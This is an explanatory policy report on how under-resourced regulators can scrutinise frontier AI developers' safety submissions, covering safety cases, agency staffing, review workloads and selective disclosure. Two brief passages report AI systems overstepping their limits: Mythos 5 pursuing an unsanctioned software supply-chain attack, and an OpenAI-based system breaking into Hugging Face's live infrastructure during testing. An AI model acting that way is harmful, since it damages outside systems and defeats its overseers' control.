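# How regulators with limited technical capacity can challenge AI safety submissions

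## What AI safety submissions are and who reviews them

An AI safety submission is a document in which an AI developer tells a government agency or the public how it manages its model's risks, or why it considers the model safe enough. Most submissions come from frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The submissions address severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyber-attack or build a biological weapon, or acting in ways that its operators cannot control.

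For several years developers wrote these documents mainly because they had promised to. Some governments now require them by law. California's statute on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, the European Union began to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Like drug and chemical regulators, the agencies that receive these documents must judge a product largely on evidence from the company that wants to sell it, and the company's staff usually understand the product far better than the agency's staff do.

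### Frameworks, model reports and safety cases

An invented case, the example filing, helps distinguish the main kinds of submission. A developer has added safeguards to a new model so that it refuses dangerous requests. Before release, the developer hires testers to try to defeat the safeguards. All 300 of their attempts fail, and the developer files a submission concluding that the safeguards hold.

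A company that submits a filing like this usually has a *safety framework*, a standing plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what the frameworks of that time had in common: a list of dangerous capabilities, thresholds above which the company would add protections, and an explanation of how it would measure the capabilities. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models. In the example, it would include the promise to bring in testers before release and say what the company would do if the testers got through.

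Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and other experts (2025). A developer that follows the code must state and justify how much risk it will accept, and describe the protections it would need at each tier of risk. It must also estimate when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state who in the company is responsible for what. Once a model is on the market, the developer must reassess this whole framework at least every 12 months.

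A *model report*, or risk report, covers a particular model and what the company found when it applied its plan. In the example filing, it describes the 300 attempts: who the testers were, what they tried, how long they had, and how often they succeeded. The code's version is the Safety and Security Model Report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers submit it before release and update it as the risks change. It documents how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, and what external evaluations found.

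A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues break it into an objective (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the developer has met the objective, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Showing that the company followed its own framework is not enough, because a safety case must also justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to release. In the example filing, the safety case is the step from "300 attempts failed" to "the safeguards hold", which the company asserts without defending.

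Getting from test results to a safety objective can take a long argument. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the objective as less than a one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No test of a model directly measures a probability that small, so the developer has to argue that the system meets the objective. In the sketch, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer then breaks this claim into "red lines", which are capabilities the model must not have, and offers evidence that the model has crossed none of them.

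Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They also acknowledge that some critics think safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many make their living from them.

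Real documents mix the three kinds. Signatories of the EU code must decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, and must report the measures and processes they used to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A Model Report can therefore contain much of what a safety case would. A document's title matters less to a reviewer than whether a given sentence is a promise, a finding or an inference, because each can go wrong in a different way. A company can keep a promise that was too weak, report a true finding but leave out unfavourable ones, or draw a conclusion that its findings do not support.

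### Who receives submissions and what they can do

Recipients' powers vary widely. Some can only read the submission, others can also test the model, and the European Commission can have a model taken off the market.

| Arrangement | What the developer provides | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework; report on each model before release | AI Office | Read, test the model, seek its restriction or recall, fine the company |
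| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Published framework; incident reports | The public and the state | Read, and check the company's claims |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published framework; incident reports | The public and the state | Read, and fine the company for violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Similar to California; yearly independent audits from 2028 | The public, the state and auditors | Read; auditors examine the company from 2028 |
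| UK, voluntary testing | Access to models, by agreement | UK AI Security Institute | Test, if the developer agrees |
| US accord (September 2026) | Access for an external auditor | A committee of the company's own board | Read the auditor's reports |

The EU has the most extensive powers. Signing the code is optional, and Samwald and colleagues note that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Developers who sign must confirm their framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and they give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million.

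Three weeks later the AI Office used the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first requests to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible harm on a very large scale, got extra questions.

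*Article 92* in the European Commission's published text of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers do not settle whether the company complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that refuses. Under *Article 93*, it may then request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also request that the company reduce a risk, but only if the evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern".

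These articles don't require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before a release. A developer files its report and goes to market, and the office has to find a reason to intervene. Its strong powers later in the process therefore depend on someone reading the submission and noticing something to question.

The American state laws rely on disclosure by companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so the statute is meant to generate evidence for later policy. It leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

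The Paypers, a trade publication, summarizes the main duties in California and New York in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California requires published frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. New York's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these duties requires a developer to give the state a model for testing or to wait for permission to release it.

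Britain, by contrast, does plenty of testing but has no law requiring it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them. In a parliamentary debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, a government speaker called it one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that it will learn of incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment of a model differs from the company's.

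The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Several bear directly on safety submissions: AISI has no statutory right of access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, developers need not produce evidence of safety before release, and the government has no power to halt a deployment. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWEEK, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government left open the possibility of putting testing before release on a statutory footing. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) publishes an exchange from 30 November in which Burnham, the Prime Minister, put four principles to a committee of MPs. One was independent verification by experts who might work inside the AI companies. Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation, so for now AISI still depends on developers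 agreeing to give it access.

The United States has a voluntary federal accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) sets out its central terms. Each company will put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether they are working, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

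The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Under the terms, the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and no public agency has a right to see their reports. The accord is the weakest arrangement in the table as a government check on companies' safety claims, though it could put outsiders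 inside all six companies sooner than any statute will.

### Adversarial review

In adversarial review, the reviewers' task is to show that a safety claim is wrong or unsupported. If capable reviewers try hard and find no serious flaw, the claim deserves somewhat more trust. Audits, peer review and model evaluation can all help these reviewers, but each serves a different purpose, and a submission can do well in all three and still be wrong.

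An *audit* compares what a company does with a standard, which is often the company's own policy. An auditor of the example filing would check that the company hired testers as it promised in its framework, and that the logs record 300 attempts and no successes. The filing could pass this audit even if the testers had little skill and only one afternoon. Auditors under the US accord are also to check whether controls work, but the company still chooses the controls.

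Scientific *peer review* is closer to what an agency wants, since the reviewer judges the reasoning as well as the record. But a journal's reviewer mostly trusts the reported data and weighs a paper's merits against its faults to decide whether it deserves publication. Given the example filing, the reviewer might ask for a fuller description of the attacks and then recommend acceptance. An agency cannot let merits offset faults in this way, because one overlooked method of attack is enough to make the filing's conclusion false, however careful the 300 attempts were.

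*Model evaluation* means giving a model tasks and recording what it does. The results are evidence, but someone still has to judge what they prove. The 300 attempts are a type of evaluation called red teaming, in which people are given permission to attack a system to find out whether its protections hold. An adversarial reviewer challenges the claim made about the system rather than the system itself. The reviewer may commission a red team to help, or may only need to read the submission closely.

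An adversarial reviewer of the example filing would start from the conclusion and ask how it could be false even though all 300 attempts failed. The testers may have been less skilled than real attackers, or may have tried 300 versions of the same trick. The company may have changed the model after the tests ended. An intelligent outsider can think of these questions in an hour, but answering them requires the testers' instructions, the logs and perhaps the model, which all belong to the company. The company's staff will also know of weaknesses that no outsider would think to ask about. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the things that developers and regulators have yet to build. How much of that capacity an agency needs depends on whether a reviewer who knows less than the applicant can still find what is wrong, which is a question older than AI.

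## How much technical capacity regulators have and how they can build it

The four parts of technical capacity are skilled people, access, computing and tools, and time. To check the example filing, an agency would need someone who can tell a skilled attack from a clumsy one, along with the testers' logs and, ideally, the model. It would also need computers and software to run its own attacks, and enough time to finish while the answer could still affect the release. Legal power doesn't guarantee any of these, and an agency can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

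### What technical capacity consists of

Regulators can have a budget for skilled staff and still not fill the posts. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had authority to fill ten posts and had filled three by February 2026. Each specialist's skills are also narrow. Someone who can judge an attack on a model's safeguards may not know whether the answer it extracts about a virus is dangerous. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has separate teams for cyber-attacks, for chemistry and biology, and for the security of AI agents, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

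*Access* depends on relationships as well as on law. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Weeks later, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyber-attack still did not have the model, according to the think tank IFP. Britain's AISI, a foreign body with no legal powers, got it immediately and published an evaluation within a week, according to CEPA, another think tank. Reviewers also need access to records. A reviewer of the example filing who had the model but no logs could run new attacks but could not find out what the 300 earlier ones were.

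*Computing and tools* matter because a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, which lets it use other programs and work through long tasks. IFP notes that evaluators must experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether it really solved the problem or the test was faulty. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing for this kind of work. Test laboratories must also contain the models they test. In October 2026 the institute published an investigation into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain.

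Time also limits what regulators can check. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks participating developers for access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes this voluntary, classified scheme. Thirty days is enough to run a good set of existing tests, but probably not to design new ones. In the EU, developers don't have to wait for approval, so a slow review continues after the product is in use.

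### What the agencies have now

Of the main public bodies, the UK's AISI has the most skill and the EU's AI Office has the most power. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre, has capable staff but little money and no authority over developers.

| Body | Funding | Staff | What it can demand from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | About 250 in August 2025; now over 100 technical staff | Nothing |
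| AI Office (EU) | €46.5m, in a 2025 comparison with AISI's first £100m | Over 140, with about 40 in the safety unit | Information, access to models, changes; can fine |
| CAISSI (US) | $10m a year, plus a temporary loan | Less than a third of AISI's | Nothing |

AISI received £66 million a year before HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million over an unspecified period. With its existing funding, the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, CEPA reports. But AISI had no power to require those fixes.

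The AI Office could have done more than complain, but it has difficulty finding the people. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament saying that the office has over 140 staff. More than 40 of them work in its safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people just before it gained its enforcement powers. Whichever count is right, a few dozen people cover every frontier developer selling in Europe. That unit and the compliance unit have 71 people in total, and the Commission expects to open about 40 more posts in them during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands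 Staffing*. Filling every post would bring the total to about 111, compared with the minimum of 200 that the German MEP Axel Voss argued in late 2024 they needed.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISSI's. Much of the difference between these comparisons comes from a temporary $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years and brings CAISSI's 2026 money to about $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISSI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its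 assigned work and $84 million for all of it.

The centre has skilled technical staff, but in 2026 it has lost its leadership and public voice. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, describes the staff as among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The director of NIST has also served as acting head since then. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

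CAISI also stopped publishing its research, though not all at once. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Yet the centre's news page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June. A letter by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) also cites a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI issued in July. So CAISI seems to have kept publishing some work on Chinese models for a while. By November, the Associated Press described the centre as having stopped publishing altogether.

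Unpublished tests can still inform officials, but outsiders cannot check them, and a state agency with no laboratory cannot use them. It is also unclear how much officials relied on them. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, and Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

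California's SB 53 requires developers to send incident reports, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The statute tells the office to review the incident reports but does not create a team of AI specialists to do so. An emergency agency is a sensible place to send urgent warnings, but judging whether 300 failed attacks support a safety claim takes different expertise. SB 53 leaves that judgment mainly to anyone who chooses to read the framework on the company's website.

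### How many reviewers the work would take

One published external review of a developer's safety submission took about four person-months for a single round. If six frontier developers, the number that signed the US accord, each filed four reports a year, an agency would need 96 person-months a year to review all 24 that thoroughly, or eight full-time reviewers.

Every number in that sum could be wrong. The table changes a few of them.

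| Assumption | Person-months a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Six developers, four filings each, one round | 96 | 8 |
| The same, with ten months of review work per person each year | 96 | About 10 |
| The first case, plus a second round at half the effort | 144 | 12 |
| One full review per developer, two weeks for each other filing | 33 | About 3 |
| Ten developers, six filings each, two full rounds | 480 | 40 |

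Most of these teams are small by government standards. IFP estimates that one technical expert in the US government costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Eight would cost $2.8 million. AISI could afford that, but it would take more than a quarter of CAISI's regular allocation. Eight reviewers would be about a fifth of the AI Office's safety unit. The team in the last row of the table would take the whole unit, leaving nobody to investigate an incident or prepare a fine.

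An agency staffed for the average workload may also fall behind in busy months. Developers tend to release models in response to each other, so three reports might arrive together. Reviewing all three within 30 days would take 12 reviewers, although the yearly average is eight. The calculation also works only if reviewers are interchangeable. If each report covers cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the agency needs specialists in each, and the others may have to wait for its only biologist.

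The four person-months cover only the review of a submission, so the estimate leaves out new red teaming and computing costs. A less experienced team would probably take longer. Even so, closely reading every frontier filing would take tens of people at most. Agencies have more trouble hiring and keeping those people than paying for a team of that size.

### Paying and hiring specialists

Regulators pay technical staff far less than leading AI companies do. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found AI Office posts advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. American agencies can pay more than the AI Office, but America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal scale at around $250,000. Most officials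 have a lower cap, and new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice that lower cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

Special pay scales narrow the gap with company pay but don't close it. AISI adds an allowance for technical talent to ordinary civil service salaries. In 2025 it advertised senior research posts at about £145,000, slightly more than half of which was the allowance. US law has comparable exceptions for senior scientists, and IFP expects CAISSI to need them for its team leaders. This pay can be enough for people who already want to do the work, and AISI hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI.

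Pay only partly explains AISI's success in hiring. For many technical roles, it can hire people of nearly any nationality. The AI Office hires only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance its staff across 27 countries. Its hiring process takes months, and candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. At least two of the AI Office's staff left for AISI in 2025. CAISI requires US citizenship, and none of its six teams was hiring when NIST last updated the centre's careers page on 30 September 2026.

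Hiring from the companies is also risky because the experience that qualifies someone to read a developer's submission can make them unacceptable to the politicians above them. Burns had the technical background the job required but was removed after four days, which observers attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer.

### Borrowing people and buying reviews

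US agencies can borrow experts from universities and non-profits on secondment (a temporary loan from their employer), and other departments can lend staff while continuing to pay them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researcher arrangements, and one CAISI team with no permanent openings takes research associates twice a year through a National Academies programme. So loans can keep some expertise coming in during a hiring freeze. But IFP calls such arrangements piecemeal and doubts that they could staff even the minimal centre, which it estimates would cost $26 million. Borrowed experts leave after a year or two, and the agency loses what they learned about how particular companies write their filings. If an AI developer lends the expert, the agency also has to keep them away from that developer's submissions, so it can't use the knowledge it wanted from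 them.

An agency can instead pay outsiders to do the review. Specialist evaluators include METR, a Californian research non-profit that tests how far models can act on their own, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour by models. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for the US government's classified tests. These centres have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies they would assess. The Federation accepts that putting another body between developers and the deciding agencies would add delay and expense.

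Contractors are useful when an agency can specify a test in advance, but less so when it doesn't know what to ask for. If an official commissions "300 attempts to defeat the safeguards" and gets 300 poor ones, the contractor has still fulfilled the contract. Somebody inside government needs enough skill to write the instructions and recognise poor work. IFP's model budget reflects this. It sets aside an amount equal to about 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, and spends most of the rest on the centre's own staff.

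### Sharing tests between countries

Public bodies that test frontier models in different countries need to build much the same tests, and might save a lot of work by building them once and sharing them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science brings together public bodies from ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes the network's published list of shared practices and open questions. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so an agency with three engineers does not have to start from nothing.

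AISI and CAISI went beyond sharing methods when they tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They were able to do this within about two weeks of the model's release partly because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anybody can download. To test a closed model, each agency needs the developer's permission or a legal order, and a government's agreement with the developer may not allow it to share the results. A joint test also does not extend one country's legal powers to another. The AI Office could use AISI's findings to decide where to look, but it would still have to gather its own evidence before it could order a recall.

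Cooperation also depends on partners wanting the same thing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it might hesitate to give the AI Office a finding that could cost an American company 3% of its turnover. If every small agency relies on the same large one, they also all suffer when it stops publishing, as CAISSI did.

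### Using AI to read the filings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an early test of AI-assisted review. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, a tool built on a large language model, to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help review clinical trial plans. An FDA official involved in an earlier pilot said that AI let him do in minutes review tasks that used to take three days. In July, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa was useful for meeting notes and summaries but had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Models have improved a great deal since, and invented studies are rarer now. They are still the kind of error a hurried reviewer is least likely to catch, because the tool was meant to spare reviewers from reading the original.

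A safer use is to have the tool find things that the reviewer can then look up, so that the reviewer can see when it is wrong. It could list every promise in a company's framework and mark those missing from the model report. It could also check whether the number of attacks in the summary matches the number in the appendix, or compare this year's filing with last year's and flag unannounced changes to thresholds.

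The time this would save depends on how much of a review is spent reading. Suppose reading takes two of the four person-months and AI halves that time. Each review then takes three person-months, and the base case requires six reviewers instead of eight. The rest of the work is arguing with the company, asking for missing records and deciding what they prove. AI can help with that too, but the agency has to be able to defend the result as its own.

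Using AI to review AI companies' filings creates two problems that the FDA does not face to the same degree. The best tool for reviewing a filing may be a model made by the company under review or by its rival. A company that knows which model will be used can also test and revise its drafts until that model produces no more objections. An agency can reduce both problems by using models from several developers and not disclosing which ones, though it would still need people who can tell a good objection from a bad one.

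### How long the FDA took

The FDA began without the expertise it is now known for. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could go ahead if the agency did not object in time, normally within 60 days. In 1960, when the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined as a reviewer, the FDA had only seven full-time and four part-time physicians to review drugs.

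One of Kelsey's first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence of safety was weak and kept asking the company for more, and each request postponed the 60-day deadline. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following year. The episode shows that one stubborn, well-trained reviewer in a tiny office can keep a dangerous drug off the market. It is weaker evidence that the office as a whole worked well, since another reviewer might have let the deadline pass.

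In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, as well as that they were safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval. The agency also had to review the thousands of drugs it had let onto the market since 1938 without asking whether they worked, and it did not have the staff to do so. In 1966 it contracted the work to the National Academy of Sciences, which convened panels of outside specialists. Turning the panels' judgments into decisions took far longer than obtaining them. By 1984 the FDA had ruled on more than 3,200 products, finding over 1,000 of them ineffective, and some cases were still open. The 1962 law had set the standard of "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies, but the FDA did not define it in its regulations until 1970.

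AISI's record suggests that an agency can hire faster than this. It employed about 250 people within two years of its founding because it had political support, money and freedom from some of the usual rules. The FDA's slower task was learning which evidence to demand, and then enforcing those demands against companies with more scientists and lawyers. It learned this largely from its own cases, and AI agencies have handled few so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026. AI agencies will also have less time to learn from each case. The FDA could spend two decades re-examining old drugs because pharmacies were still selling them, but a frontier model may be replaced before its first review is finished.

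## What developers know that regulators do not

A well-staffed agency can still reach the wrong answer if the developer has evidence that the agency never sees, a problem economists call *information asymmetry*. In the example filing, the agency knows only what the company chose to write down, while the company also knows who attacked the model, what they tried, and whether it ran other tests that it left out.

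### Four ways a submission can mislead

The example filing could mislead the agency in four ways. The company may have withheld results, perhaps from an earlier round of testing in which some attacks worked. It may have falsified results by reporting attempts that nobody made. It may not have disclosed a choice of method, such as a rule that an attack succeeds only if the model gives complete instructions for a weapon. Or the safeguards may have a weakness that nobody at the company has noticed.

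A company knows no more than the agency does about a weakness it hasn't noticed, so there is no information asymmetry, and this affects the choice of remedy. To uncover withheld results, an agency has to find out which tests took place, and to uncover falsified ones, it has to inspect the original records. It can deal with unstated choices by making the company state and defend them. These remedies don't reveal a weakness the company is unaware of, which will only come out through further testing or an accident.

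Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre, describes a risk of that kind in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He reports that a system using OpenAI's models broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the system's hacking ability. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test. During those five days, ordering OpenAI to disclose all known risks would not have revealed the break-in.

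### Reading silence as bad news

A regulator might assume the worst about anything a developer leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this scepticism can force a company to disclose everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. He suggested that a regulated firm is in much the same position with its regulator.

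Suppose the safety of each developer's model is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and every value is equally likely. Each developer has tested its model, knows its number, and wants the regulator to believe it is high. If all of them stay silent, the regulator's best guess about each is the average, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 gain by proving their numbers, so they do. The silent developers now all lie between 0 and 0.5, and the regulator lowers its guess to 0.25. Developers above 0.25 then disclose theirs, the guess falls to 0.125, and this continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosure. Through this process, which economists call *unraveling*, the regulator learns every number without inspecting anything.

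Milgrom's result requires that disclosure has no cost and that the regulator can detect any withholding. The first condition rarely holds exactly in AI, because a detailed account of an attack that nearly worked could help criminals or competitors. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that costs prevent full disclosure only if they outweigh the benefits of disclosing. An agency can keep them low by accepting sensitive results in confidence, as the AI Office does with unredacted frameworks.

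Detecting an omission is much harder. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. One of his answers was that shareholders don't know whether the manager has a forecast at all. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the point, the audience cannot tell deliberate silence from ignorance. A developer that reports no test of some danger may have withheld a bad result or may never have run the test, and a developer that is withholding nothing cannot easily prove it.

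Suppose that only half of the developers have a test result and the others have nothing to disclose. The regulator can no longer assume that every silent developer is the least safe, because many are untested, and untested developers have an average safety of 0.5. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for an untested one.

The developers that have results will settle on a cutoff, disclosing anything above it and withholding anything below. The cutoff must equal the regulator's guess about a silent developer, since a developer exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way. Call the share of developers with a result *p* and the cutoff *t*. The silent group then contains a share 1 − *p* of all developers, who are untested and average 0.5, and a share *p* × *t*, who are hiding a result and average *t*/2. Setting *t* equal to the average of the whole group gives

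*t* = [0.5(1 − *p*) + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

and solving for the cutoff gives

*t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*

When *p* is 0.5, the cutoff is about 0.41. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 are untested and another 207 are hiding a result.

| Developers with a result | They withhold results below | Silent developers, out of 1,000 | Of these, hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 707 | 207 |
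| 90% | 0.24 | 316 | 216 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 100 | 90 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some developers will keep hiding bad results until almost all developers test. When 90% of developers have a result, about a quarter of those, the ones with the worst results, still hide them. That is slightly more developers than were hiding results when only half had one. The regulator can be fairly confident that a given silent developer is hiding something, but it can't tell which third of the silent group has no result to hide.

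Real regulators are worse off than this, because they don't know *p* and because a developer usually has many results instead of one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a trader who can leave early losses out of a trading record because the audience doesn't know when the record began. The company in the example filing could do the same with its testing. Suppose one attack in 100 would get through its safeguards. A round of 300 attempts would then have about a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks. If the company runs 20 rounds, the chance that at least one finds none is about 63%, and the company can truthfully file that round.

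### Registering tests in advance

Milgrom's argument holds again if the regulator knows about a test before anyone knows its result. If a developer must register a test before running it, *p* becomes 1 for that test, and the regulator can fairly treat a missing result as bad news.

The register entry for the example filing would list the model version, the testers and how many hours they had, the number of attempts, what would count as a success, and the company's reporting deadline. If the company had registered 20 rounds and filed results from only one, an official who knew nothing about AI could ask for the other 19. The official could also check whether the company had planned 300 attempts from the start or stopped there because none had succeeded yet.

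Antidepressant trials are a good test of how much this matters, because drug companies told the FDA more about them than they told readers of medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative or questionable.

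A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA judged 51% to be positive. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did.

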